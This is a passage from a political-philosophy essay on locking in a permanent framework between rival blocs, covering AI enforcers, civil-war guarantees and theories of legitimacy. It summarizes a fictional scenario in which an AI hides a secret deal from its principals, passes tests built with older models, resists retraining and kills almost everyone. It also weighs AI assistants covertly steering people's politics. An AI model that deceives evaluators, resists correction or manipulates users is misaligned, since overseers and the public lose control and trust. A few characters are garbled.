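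The results favoured Rawls. In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. The next three studies gave ratios of 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5, and the two smaller ratios came from much larger samples. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect.

The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people now had a selfish reason to switch principles. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen to maximize the harvest, 29% and 33% kept that principle, respectively. The veil had no clear effect on whether people kept their principle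 in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were bots, or in the fifth.

Fairness seems to have mattered more than caution. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. If A and B reasoned the same way, their deal would be motivated by fairness as well as by the wish for insurance in Moorhouse's model.

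The experiment is very different from a contest between blocs. The harvest bonus was at most £1.50 and the second choice was hypothetical. Even so, about a third of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off abandoned that principle. Participants also could have drawn any of the four fields, including the worst, whereas A and B cannot turn out to be C and so have less reason to think about its position.

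### Between a truce and a principle

If A and B sign only to insure themselves, they have made a truce, because the winner will lose its reason to keep the terms when it wins. An ordinary truce gives a weak party roughly what it is strong enough to demand, but an equal split signed at even odds promises the loser half, however weak it becomes. If the odds were 99 to 1, the terms would also follow strength, and the deal would differ little from an ordinary truce.

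Without outside enforcement, the winner would need a principle to keep the deal. It could be as modest as the principle that a party should keep a promise it made on fair terms even when doing so turns out to be burdensome. Rawls similarly required people behind the veil of ignorance to choose only principles they expect to be able to honour whatever their position turns out to be. A and B could accept the principle of keeping promises for different reasons. B's faith may treat an oath as a duty to God, and A's people may think that free choice includes the freedom to bind oneself.

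The deal is therefore a truce when the parties sign it, and it would have to become a principled agreement to last once they know who leads. Weidinger and colleagues found that people who chose behind the veil more often stood by a fair principle even when it put them at a disadvantage, which gives some hope that this can happen. But even a winner that kept every promise would owe C nothing under the deal unless A and B had included C in it.

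## What enforcement by AI changes

A winner too unprincipled to keep its promise willingly might still keep it if something stronger forced it to. Hobbes wanted a sovereign for this purpose. A and B have none, but advanced AI might let them build one. If no party could ever defeat the enforcer, nobody would gain by breaking the rules, however powerful they became. B would also have no reason to attack early for fear of A's later demands, because A could not back them with force. The ban on force would be equally stable whether A obeyed it on principle or because it had no choice.

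If this is right, Rawls's objection to a truce, that it lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it, no longer applies once the enforcer is running. As far as stability goes, a permanent framework could then rest on self-interest alone.

### How AI could hold rules fixed

Enforcement usually decays because people carry it out. Judges reinterpret old texts, and soldiers change sides. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these weaknesses. Computers can store a detailed statement of goals almost without loss, as long as something keeps copying it and correcting errors. No text covers every case, so an institution could also store AI systems that understand what its founders wanted and ask them about new cases centuries later. Many copies could check one another's decisions, and if one copy's aims drifted, the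 institution could replace it with an earlier version.

"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This conclusion leaves open whether those powers would agree to do this. The institution's builders would also need to reliably give a very capable AI system the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do.

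For A, B and C, the enforcer's goals would be the framework's three rules, which are far less than a full set of values. Its power could not be so limited, because it would have to be able to defeat A to keep A out of C even when A is strongest.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025 by the research group AI Futures Project, describes a treaty enforced by AI. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are close to war in 2028, and each side's leading AI system steers the negotiations. The two systems design a third, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with these at the same pace, under international monitoring.

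According to an appendix, enforcement by AI removes the need for trust or goodwill. A country could hide a few data centers from the inspectors, but once most of its infrastructure runs Consensus-1, the AI will use that infrastructure to look for them.

In one ending of the scenario, the American system is loyal, but the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, does not serve China's interests, and the public treaty hides a private deal between the two systems. American diplomats suspect DeepCent-2 and offer a set of tests. The Chinese use older models to build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. Around 2030, AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government that signed the treaty. In the other ending, neither country's system is loyal. Consensus-1 inherits the aims of both and kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

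The story shows where the weak point is, though it is not evidence that any of this would happen. With an enforcer, B has to trust whoever designs the enforcer and whoever tests it, instead of trusting A. If B's engineers need AI to understand the design, they also have to trust that AI. According to the appendix, nobody could build such an enforcer today, but designing one should be easy once researchers can align superintelligence.

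How much the parties' own motives matter depends on how developed the AI enforcer is. For some time after the parties sign, it will not work at all. Then it may work but still be weak enough for someone to defeat, and only later could it become too strong for anyone to defeat.

### Before the enforcer works

In a follow-up scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), it takes nearly a year to make enough of the special chips. Until then, the treaty depends on measures that inspectors can check by eye. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so nobody can train a model on them. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5% of the total. The economy suffers, some people want to withdraw, and the treaty could collapse at any time.

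*AI 2027* considers a country that defects when the replacement is 30% complete. It has to fight the other country's entire infrastructure as well as the converted 30% of its own. If A and B each have 100 units of computing power, A would have 70 units against 130. More generally, if A has *a* units, B has *b*, and both have converted a share *r* of their chips, A has the larger force only if

(1 − *r*)*a* > *b* + *ra*

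which means that *r* is less than (1 − *b*/*a*)/2. With equal numbers of chips, A never has the advantage. With twice as many as B, it has the advantage until a quarter of the chips have changed over. Once half have done so, no lead in numbers is enough.

A lead in models is harder to contain. If each of A's unconverted chips does the work of *q* ordinary chips, A has the larger force as long as *r* < (*q* − *b*/*a*)/(*q* + 1).

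| A's position | Share of chips converted before A loses its advantage |
|---|---|
| Equal chips, equal models | None |
| Twice as many chips as B | 25% |
| Ten times as many chips as B | 45% |
| Equal chips, models twice as effective | 33% |
| Equal chips, models ten times as effective | 82% |

The table shows when A's motives matter, although adding up chips is a crude way to predict a war. A leader that could still win but can see that period ending has the same reason to strike early as a declining power in Fearon's model. B is too weak to deter A. If A goes on converting its chips, it is either being cautious, perhaps because it doubts its own lead, or acting on principle. C has too few chips to shift the count either way.

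Moorhouse's paper for Forethought suggests that the two sides could also get through this period by growing in proportion and watching each other closely, so that neither could win by a single act of cheating and each could punish a small one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 followed similar logic by limiting defences, which left both superpowers vulnerable. Balanced growth works only if both sides value decades of cooperation more than one large gain, and a side that is ahead has to slow down to begin it. Either side can also end the arrangement by withdrawing, as the United States did from the 1972 treaty in 2002.

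### What civil wars suggest about guarantees

After an ordinary treaty, each state keeps its army, so a state that discovers cheating can still defend itself. A and B would lose that protection as they converted their chips. The nearest precedent is the end of a civil war, when the two sides have to merge their forces.

The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that this is why civil wars so seldom end in a negotiated peace. Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. Walter found that enemies in a civil war could often reach a compromise, though many scholars had thought they could not. In 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied, the two sides held serious talks, and nearly all of these talks led to at least a ceasefire. Only eight led to a lasting settlement. Peace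 treaties in China, Greece, Vietnam and several other countries broke down within a year.

Walter argued that these agreements failed because each side had to disarm before it could be sure that the other would. Even a plan that was 95% safe might be unacceptable if the other 5% meant annihilation. An outside state could solve this problem by protecting both sides in the meantime. She rated a public promise to intervene as a weak guarantee, at least 500 soldiers on the ground as a moderate one, and at least 10,000 as a strong one. She counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years. Talks with a guarantee always succeeded, whatever the combatants' goals, ideology or ethnicity, while talks without one usually failed.

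Walter's later book *Committing to Peace* used data up to 1992 and again found that civil wars rarely end in a settlement without active outside help. The warring groups also needed guaranteed places in the first postwar government.

Seventeen negotiations is a small sample, and outside states may have offered guarantees mainly where peace was already likely. Dwyer noted in *Window for Peace* (2017) that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about, so this possibility is hard to rule out. Walter herself accepts that 10,000 foreign soldiers make it hard to distinguish guaranteeing a settlement from imposing one.

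*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador gives some reason to think they are not. The government and the rebels made peace in 1992 with the help of United Nations observers and police, who could not have stopped either army. The rebels disarmed, became a political party, and won the presidency in 2009.

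Some of the settlements Walter counts as successes look worse over a longer period. Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed the safety of Sudan's southern rebels in 1972. Soldiers overthrew him two years later, and in 1983 Sudan's president abolished the south's autonomy and the war resumed. In Zimbabwe, Britain guaranteed the transition of 1979–80 and then left. Within a few years the new government's troops were killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where the government's main rival had its support. Walter counts the Lebanese war of 1975–76 as settled under a Syrian guarantee, but most historians date the war's end to 1990, and Syria's army stayed until 2005.

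This is decent evidence that a guarantor helps people through the dangerous period of disarmament, but weak evidence about permanent enforcement. An AI enforcer would not lose interest or fall in a coup, so it might have saved the Sudanese settlement. An AI enforcer with the wrong aims would be more like the Syrian army in Lebanon, but unlike that army, it might never leave.

### While someone could still beat it

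Suppose the enforcer is now working with a strength of 120, while A has 100 and B has 80. Neither bloc could beat it alone, but together they could. If both wanted C's land, or no longer wanted to allow free exit, they could overthrow the enforcer or replace it with one that has different orders. C is then safe only if at least one bloc refuses to join. Under a truce, a bloc would refuse only if it disliked its share of the spoils. A bloc that thought conquest wrong would refuse whatever its share, and one such bloc would be enough, since it and the enforcer together are stronger than the other bloc.

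Either bloc might also invent something that let it win alone. To prevent this, the parties would have to restrain their own AI research or make sure that the enforcer's abilities grew faster than theirs. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up, a "speed limit" replaces a ban on AI research once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's chips. Such a restriction amounts to a fourth rule in the framework. A would lose far more from it than C would, and would have to accept it while still able to refuse.

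The enforcer would depend on technicians for a time, as a government with robot soldiers would. Members of A who thought the rules were a swindle could sabotage the enforcer or ignore sabotage by others. They would be more likely to report a plot if they thought the rules were fair. Wide moral support would therefore make the enforcer unbeatable sooner.

### Disputes over what the rules mean

After that day, A's motives no longer affect whether A obeys, but the enforcer still has to work out what obedience requires. Suppose A diverts a river using dams inside its own territory, and C's fields dry up, so C's people have to leave. No soldier has crossed a border, so A has done nothing wrong on a narrow reading of the ban on force.

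An institution like the one Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could ask its stored AI systems what the founders intended. This works if the founders shared a purpose, so C's fate could depend on why A and B signed. If both signed because they thought no community should be able to destroy another, the enforcer has a good reason to stop the dams. If they signed a truce, they may have agreed only on the words, each hoping the words would turn out to favour it. The enforcer would then have no shared intention to recover, and whoever designed its method of interpretation would in effect have decided the case.

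The Treaty of Waitangi led to a dispute of this kind. In 1840 the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed an agreement whose English text gave the Crown sovereignty over New Zealand. The Māori text, which most of the chiefs signed, gave the Crown something closer to "governance" and promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands. For more than a century the Crown and the settlers' governments largely acted on the English version, because they were stronger. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, which New Zealand's parliament had created in 1975, found that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up their sovereignty. If an unbeatable enforcer had adopted the English reading at the start, no later finding could have changed how the treaty was applied.

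If the framework allowed amendments, the parties' motives would matter again whenever someone proposed one. They would also matter in anything the rules didn't cover. For example, A could refuse to sell medicine to C without breaking any of the three rules.

### Why a plural society might refuse

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib questioned whether anyone would create such an enforcer. They point out that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument relies on a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, which no institution in history has had. Liberal democracies have many defences against such an institution, including elections, separated powers and individual rights. Their citizens would have little reason to give one institution that much power, since democracy is meant to ensure that nobody holds it. Groups with different values can already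 make deals through contracts, elections and legislation, which vary in how binding they are and how long they last. Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why these groups would want a deal that AI could make almost unbreakable.

This is convincing about politics inside A, but the best reply comes from another part of their paper. They adopt an account of democracy by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite facing a revolt promises to share its wealth. The poor know that the danger of revolt will pass and that the elite will then stop paying. If they could credibly threaten a revolt in only one year out of five, a promise of 3 a year would bring them 3 over the five years, not 15. The elite therefore gives up power by granting them the vote, which is hard to take back, because nobody would have believed a weaker promise.

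A and B have the same problem but fewer ways to solve it. They share no electorate or legislature, and no court that could hold A to a contract after A had won. Goldstein and Salib also argue that institutions that commit states to peace become more valuable as war becomes more destructive. Two blocs that fear each other could therefore want a dominant institution even if neither would accept one at home. A dominant institution could also appear without anybody's consent if one bloc gained a decisive strategic advantage.

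Their objection still lowers the odds that A and B would agree on an enforcer. A's parliament might refuse to ratify a treaty that placed its army under a machine it could never dismiss. The framework might then go for decades without an enforcer, or with one that somebody could still defeat. The parties' motives matter most under those conditions, so the less likely an unbeatable enforcer is, the more the framework needs principles.

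### From truce to consensus

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls argues that a truce can grow into an overlapping consensus as the parties' motives for keeping it change. In his account, people tired of religious war reluctantly accept some liberal principles because the alternative is more fighting. Most of them do not have tightly organized worldviews, so they can come to value the new rules without asking whether the rules follow from their religion. If they later notice a conflict, many will adjust their religious beliefs to fit the rules.

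The result is a *constitutional consensus*. People now support elections and certain basic political rights for their own sake, but they disagree about what justifies these rights and which other rights citizens should have. Rawls thinks such a consensus reduces conflict by taking the most divisive questions off the political agenda. It also rewards people who compromise and treat their opponents fairly. To win votes or court cases, groups have to persuade people outside their own faith, which pushes them to develop ideas of justice that others can share. Judges and legislators also have to settle cases that the basic rights don't cover. Over generations, these pressures can deepen and widen the agreement into an overlapping consensus.

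The process depends on trust. Rawls holds that when people see others do their part in a fair arrangement with "evident intention", they come to trust those others and want to do their own part too. This trust grows as the cooperation lasts.

An enforcer could interrupt this process by hiding people's intentions. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A is principled. When tempted to break the rules, a principled A would keep them 95% of the time, and an A that was only keeping a truce would keep them half the time. If A resists one temptation, B should raise its estimate that A is principled to about 66%. After five, the estimate should be about 96%. If a perfect enforcer makes both kinds of A comply every time, B learns nothing from A's compliance, and its estimate should stay at 50% however long A complies.

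In the experiments reported in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that people under a binding contract credited the other side's cooperation to the contract, which left little basis for trusting the person. When the contract was not binding, they credited the person, and trust developed more easily.

In *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism* (2003), Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach tested how the threat of a fine affects generosity. An investor could send up to 10 units of money to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one version, the investor could also threaten a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than the investor asked for. Trustees returned the smallest share of what they had received when the investor threatened the fine,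 and the largest share when the investor could have threatened it but chose not to. The threat reduced returns most when the investor asked for an unfairly large share, while trustees who considered the threat fair were about as generous as they were without it.

We can only infer how these results apply to an AI enforcer, since the participants were individuals playing for small sums and no AI system enforced anything. A neutral enforcer that A and B had both chosen might cause less resentment than a threat from one of them. But neither bloc could then hold back a threat it was free to use, which was the gesture that worked best in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment.

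Conviction can grow despite enforcement. West Germans adopted their constitution in 1949 under Allied occupation, and the Allies kept the power to overrule their government until 1955. In a 1959 survey by the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba, only 7% of West Germans named their political institutions as a source of pride. By 1978 the figure was 31%. Prosperity surely helped. It probably also helped that the Allies gave up most of their control early, so West Germans spent most of those years keeping the rules themselves.

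A permanent enforcer could not step back in this way, but A and B could limit what it enforced. If it guaranteed only the ban on force and the rule against tampering, neither bloc would risk destruction by trusting the other in smaller matters, such as trade, student exchanges or the treatment of people who leave. Each would sometimes have the chance to cheat and could show that it had not done so. C's teenagers and B's doubters would be worse off, because their right to leave would depend on their own governments while trust between the blocs was growing.

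## Which basis makes a permanent framework legitimate

Even with an unbeatable enforcer, legitimacy could be a reason to prefer a principled agreement to a truce. Sparta's order, for example, was stable, but the helots had no obligation to support it.

Rawls judges an order's legitimacy by whether it is justifiable to the people it binds, and Horton by whether they accept it. Fabian Wendt stresses the moral value of peace. The same agreement can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

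### Justifiability

Rawls holds that political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials we can reasonably expect all citizens, as free and equal, to endorse. Rossi (2010), in *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy*, treats this *liberal principle of legitimacy* as the leading example of the view that power needs a kind of free consent. This consent is hypothetical and depends on what people have reason to endorse, not on what they have signed or what motivates them.

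The ban on force could therefore be legitimate even if A signed it purely out of fear, because B and C have good reason to endorse it. A rule that A sincerely believes in could still be illegitimate. If A worded free exit so that B had to admit A's recruiters to every school, A's people might see this as a duty to the young, but nobody could reasonably expect B's believers to agree. C has as strong a claim to a justification as A does, regardless of the size of C's army.

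### Acceptance

Horton judges an order's legitimacy by whether the people subject to it acknowledge its authority. In an essay in Biblioteca della libertà's *Deep Disagreement and Political Legitimacy* (2018), he says people may accept a modus vivendi for almost any reason, including self-interest, except serious direct threats. People who obey because of such threats live under a tyranny, even if they have signed an agreement.

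For Horton, people acknowledge an order because it meets standards they already hold. Their acceptance doesn't create legitimacy the way a signature creates a contract. He cites Hume's remark that the English consented to their king because they believed he was the lawful heir by birth. They could be wrong about this, for example if the king was an impostor.

A truce between A and B could meet this standard, since both may fear war even if neither has threatened the other. A might acknowledge the framework because its parliament ratified a treaty, and B because its clergy swore an oath. C's case is more doubtful. If A and B told C to sign or lose its land, C's signature would not count, even if the rules were the same.

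Horton also infers acceptance from behaviour, such as taking part in politics or bringing disputes to the courts. Such behaviour is good evidence when people have an alternative. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Free exit would let people leave B or C, but they could not leave a framework that covers the world. A farmer in C may therefore complain to the inspectors only because there is nobody else to complain to.

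Permanence creates another problem for this standard. Horton calls basic institutions "always in a sense 'provisional'", because people affirm them by continuing to engage with them. He also grants that a modus vivendi has no claim on those who clearly refuse to be party to it. If C withdrew its acceptance after a century, the framework would lose its legitimacy over C, but the enforcer would keep applying it to C.

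### The moral worth of peace

In an interview with Marshall, *why compromise why peace*, Wendt calls peace a great achievement even where there is no justice, since most other goods depend on it. He regards modus vivendi arrangements as tools for securing peace, some morally better than others. His example of peace that falls short of justice is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, under which serious crimes went unpunished for the sake of peace.

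By this standard, A and B have a strong moral reason to sign even if the terms are unfair to C, since a war between them would probably ruin C too. But the standard may allow very unfair terms. In March 1861, after seven Southern states had seceded, the US Congress tried to keep the peace by passing a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress interfere with slavery in the states. Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making this guarantee irrevocable. That peace would have left nearly four million people enslaved, but war broke out before enough states had ratified the amendment.

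The philosopher Avishai Margalit calls the worst kind of deal a "rotten compromise". Wendt thinks politicians may sometimes have to make even these. That is plausible when the alternative is a massacre and the deal can be undone later. Lock-in makes the deal irreversible, so any injustice in it has to be weighed by its effect on everyone who will ever live under it, and a peace that would be justified for twenty years may not be justified for two thousand.

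A worthwhile peace also doesn't show that anyone has a right to rule. Wendt (2016), in *On Realist Legitimacy*, asks how some people could acquire such a right if all are equals, and argues that neither Horton nor the British philosopher Bernard Williams has an answer. *Two Conceptions of Legitimacy* (2017) replies that Wendt is judging them by a question they never asked. This is a fair defense of a theorist who wants to understand why people recognize some regimes and not others. But C's farmers would want to know whether resisting would be wrong, so Wendt's question is the right one for them.

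### Williams's basic legitimation demand

Williams looked for a standard of legitimacy within politics itself, without starting from a moral theory. He took the first political question to be how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation (Aytac 2021, *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*). A tyrant can produce order by terrorizing people, but then they need protection from the tyrant. So a state that does more than wage war on its subjects has to offer each of them an acceptable justification of its power, a requirement Williams called the *basic legitimation demand*.

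If A imposed the framework on C and said only that it was stronger, it would be acting like a mugger, who doesn't care whether you think he deserves your wallet. Once A says that C would be *wrong* to resist, it owes C a reason. The reason has to make sense to C's people in light of their own beliefs, which is why Williams thought that many non-liberal states of the past were legitimate. B could justify its government to its own believers by citing scripture, but it would need a different justification for A and C.

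Williams added a safeguard, the *critical theory principle*. People's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it. For example, if a state teaches children that it is just, and they approve of it as adults because of that teaching, their approval does not help justify the state.

Read strictly, the principle might rule out every long-lived order, because after a century nearly everyone under the framework would have grown up with it and gone to schools it had influenced. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams proposed a narrower test, which is whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. A teenager in B who discovers that her teachers hid the right to leave would probably trust them less, but she may not care if she discovers only that the state paid their salaries.

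Aytac thinks the principle still applies too broadly. Suppose some of A's citizens accept the framework because the policing of B makes them proud of A. The framework's power has produced their acceptance, but nobody has coerced or indoctrinated them. Aytac would apply the principle only where rulers dominate the people whose acceptance they cite. This seems right about A's citizens, but their pride gives B no reason to think the framework legitimate.

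The principle also limits what a survey can prove. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, argues that researchers can measure how well a power structure fits its subjects' values, but that a good fit does not by itself show whether the structure is legitimate. Even if 90% of C's people approved of the framework, someone would still have to find out what had formed their views.

### Acceptance produced by AI

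AI could make acceptance much easier to produce. Suppose A wants C to join the framework and supplies the assistants that C's people use every day.

An assistant could covertly promote the framework in conversations about other things. Acceptance won this way would probably fail the test in *Truth and Truthfulness*, since many people would give up their new views if they learned where those views came from.

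Hidden persuasion might have little effect on adults who already had opinions and could hear other people's. A child in C who had talked to one of A's assistants since she was four would have neither protection.

Open persuasion is harder to judge. Suppose 40% of C's people favour joining, and in the week before a vote an assistant talks to every voter and wins over a third of the others. The framework would have 60% support. Nobody would have hidden anything, and many voters might think afterwards that they had heard good arguments.

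Williams's principle concerns coercive power, which does not include argument. Whether such a vote would count seems to depend mostly on whether C's people could have heard the other side from an equally good assistant. If the enforcer's operators also ran every assistant, C's approval would mean very little. Parties who wanted later generations' acceptance to count would have to keep those operators from running the systems people ask about politics. A truce gives A no reason to do this, because it does not depend on C's sincere acceptance.

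### Whether a modus vivendi can be legitimate

Rossi argues that a modus vivendi cannot supply the free consent that liberals want. He defines it as the result of virtually unrestricted bargaining, in which the parties need only reach a stable agreement, and it hardly matters if they do so "at gunpoint, under the effect of propaganda". But liberals care about consent only because they assume a free person gave it.

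Rossi argues that a ban on coercion, if added to a modus vivendi, would have to keep people's consent free however power later shifted. Rules strong enough to guarantee this would be about as morally demanding as Rawls's idea of the reasonable, and the modus vivendi would become close to an overlapping consensus. If someone instead defends a modus vivendi by pointing to the peace it secures, then peace justifies the terms and consent plays no part.

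Horton replies to Rossi that he never promised liberal legitimacy. He thinks many non-liberal regimes are legitimate and is happy to separate modus vivendi from liberalism. His position is consistent, but it gives up the protection dissenters in B and C would most want.

Rossi does not conclude that Rawls is right. People disagree too deeply for any constitution to win everyone's free consent, and a theorist who counts only reasonable people's consent has to defend that restriction. Rossi suggests that liberals might do better to argue directly for their values. A would then defend free exit by saying that people ought to be able to leave, and admit that some of B's clergy will never agree. That would be more honest, but A would still be claiming authority over people based on a belief they reject.

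Ferrara (2018), in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, objects that defenders of modus vivendi bring back the moral standards they set out to avoid. Gray puts peace before justice but then refuses any peace that violates universal human values. Ferrara compares this to a pacifist who makes an exception for self-defence and so becomes a just-war theorist, though a strict one. A consistent defender would have to prefer any peace to conflict, even a "Hitlerian peace". Sleat (2019), in *Modus vivendi and legitimacy*, similarly concludes that the theory is coherent and distinct only if providing order is enough to make a regime legitimate.

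Gray could accept most of this without giving up much. His theory is partly moral, but people need to agree on far less to share a short list of evils than to share a conception of justice. B's clergy and A's judges can both condemn genocide while disagreeing about schools, marriage and taxes. This difference of degree matters, just as the difference between a strict and a lenient just-war theory can have serious consequences for civilians.

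Critics have made the same charge against Williams, and Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, answers that they mischaracterize the demand. Williams derives it from the difference between ruling people and terrorizing them, and he takes that difference to be part of what politics is. This reply explains why A would have to justify itself to C if it wanted to *govern* C. But it gives A no reason to govern C rather than seize its land, and such a reason seems to require a moral claim.

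Ferrara would keep modus vivendi as a part of Rawls's theory. Rawls describes societies as moving in stages from truce to consensus, but in Ferrara's version some citizens can support a constitution on principle while others support it from prudence, or support only parts of it on principle. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and an order that everybody supports only from prudence is close to arbitrary power. The framework could easily take this mixed form, with A and C supporting free exit on principle and B accepting it from prudence. Ferrara requires the authorities to act in line with the views of every member, including the weak ones, so a framework that A and B found convenient would fail if it ignored C.

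### Terms that mirror strength

Rossi quotes a definition by Gaus in which the division of gains in a modus vivendi depends crucially on the parties' relative power. Suppose A, B and C have 100 units to divide, and each would get a certain payoff if they failed to agree. One common bargaining rule gives each party its no-deal payoff plus an equal share of whatever the deal adds. If the no-deal payoffs are *a*, *b* and *c*, A's share is

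*a* + (100 − *a* − *b* − *c*)/3

and the formula for the others is the same with *b* or *c* in front.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No-deal payoffs while A and B are equal** | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Shares if they sign then** | 46.7 | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| **No-deal payoffs after A pulls ahead** | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| **Shares if they sign then** | 66.7 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

In both cases the deal adds 20 units. Each unit of strength B loses reduces its share by one unit. If the parties could renegotiate, B might hope to lead one day, and if each bloc led half the time, both would average 46.7. Lock-in makes the shares on the date of signing permanent, so if the parties sign while A is ahead, B gets 26.7 for good. B would have received 20 more if they had signed a few years earlier, and the timing of an agreement is a very poor reason for one people to have less than another forever.

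C could lose some or all of its 6.7. The rule gives C a third of the gain only on the assumption that the deal needs C's signature. If A and B can sign without C, they can keep the whole 20 units. C can also lose when A grows stronger at nobody's expense. With no-deal payoffs of 55, 40 and 0, the deal adds only 5 units and the shares are 56.7, 41.7 and 1.7. C's share falls by three quarters even though nothing about C has changed.

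In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He discussed the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's example of two musicians who can hear each other through a wall. If they both play at once, Луke, a pianist, would rather have silence, but Matthew, a trumpeter, would still rather have the noise. Matthew has less to lose if talks fail, so Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings of playing and Luke 17. Rawls thought this had plainly gone wrong and that the calculation lacked a morally acceptable starting point. A一 permanent framework based on each side's missiles and chips would lack one too.

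Wendt also denies that this sort of division has moral authority. He told Marshall that nobody has a duty to compromise so that each side concedes equally relative to what it could gain or lose. Friends choosing a holiday should consider each other's interests, but they need not work out who would lose less by staying at home. By the same reasoning, A should consider what C's people need to live as they wish, which may be much more than 6.7.

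The United Nations still operates under a bargain made in 1945. Its Charter gave permanent seats on the Security Council, with vetoes, to five of the victors of the Second World War, and it cannot be amended unless all five ratify the change. India, then under British rule, has no permanent seat, although it is now the world's most populous country. The founders had a good reason for the veto, since the strongest states might not have joined without it, but that reason gives Indians little cause to think the terms fair.

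An early deal would at least be made while A and B are equal, but it would not help C, which is weak whether the deal is made early or late.

### Principles written by the strong

Stronger parties can decide which principles go into an agreement, as well as who gets what. In April 1919, Japan asked the commission drafting the Covenant of the League of Nations to endorse the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. Eleven of the seventeen delegates voted in favour. Woodrow Wilson, the chair, ruled that the proposal had failed because the vote was not unanimous, although the commission had settled other questions by majority.

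A could also influence the framework's principles less openly. Its lawyers and AI systems might write the first draft, and their idea of what is reasonable might become the standard. In a passage that Rossi quotes, the philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that the restraint liberals ask of everyone seems "with suspicious frequency" to favour the moral views liberals already hold. One could check each principle by asking whether A would accept it if B had written it and were the stronger of the two. Free exit might well pass, but a clause allowing intervention wherever people lack "adequate choice" probably would not.

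Principled terms do give C grounds to object when A breaks them. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said in a speech that the United States was violating the principles of its own Declaration of Independence. C's farmers could make the same kind of argument if A broke a principle it had signed, whereas a truce contains no promise to treat them justly. But Americans were able to change their constitution, and in 1865, after a civil war, they abolished slavery. After lock-in, C might convince everyone in A that a rule was unjust and still be unable to change it.

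People who reject the principles from the start are in a worse position. Suppose a sect in B believes that God forbids anyone to leave the faith. Its members count as unreasonable in Rawls's sense, though critics dispute who should decide that. In a democracy, a sect that loses the vote can keep arguing and hope to win later. Lock-in would remove that chance and bind the sect's descendants to a decision made before they were born.

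How much a permanent framework wrongs later generations depends on the principle it fixes. A ban on force does them little wrong, because people who want to conquer their neighbours can hardly complain that their neighbours refuse to let them. But thoughtful people disagree about how old a child must be to leave home against her parents' wishes, and someone on the losing side could fairly ask what entitled one generation to settle the question permanently.

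### People who were not at the signing

A permanent framework will mostly bind people who had no say in it. Suppose A, B and C together have a steady population of one billion and everyone lives to 80, so there are 12.5 million births a year. After two centuries, the people alive at the signing would make up 29% of everyone who had lived under the framework. After a thousand years, they would make up about 7%.

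A truce offers the others nothing in their own right, because its terms depend on how much trouble each party could cause when it was negotiated. The unborn can cause none, so they have to rely on the affection of people who might be negotiating under threat. A government in B that fears losing a war next year may give up future generations' share of space to keep its cities.

Rawls's approach offers future people more than a modus vivendi does. The rules must be justifiable to them because they will live under those rules, and the imagined choosers behind his veil of ignorance do not know which generation they belong to. But living people have to imagine what those choosers would accept. The drafters of the League of Nations Covenant could not agree on racial equality in 1919, and the drafters of a permanent framework would probably have similar blind spots.

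On Horton's view, each generation can acknowledge the framework afresh, which is an advantage over any theory that relies on the original signatures. But this acknowledgement means little if refusing it has no effect. Under Wendt's standard, the unborn have a large interest in the agreement, because a war could leave them a ruined world or prevent them from existing. The amendment of 1861 might also have met this standard, even though its burdens would have fallen heavily on enslaved children not yet born.

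Thomas Jefferson thought no generation could bind the next. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but do not own it. He calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that regular expiry would bring dangerous uncertainty. He added that the dead leave improvements behind, and that their heirs may owe something in return, for example when one generation borrows to fight off a conquest that would have harmed the next.

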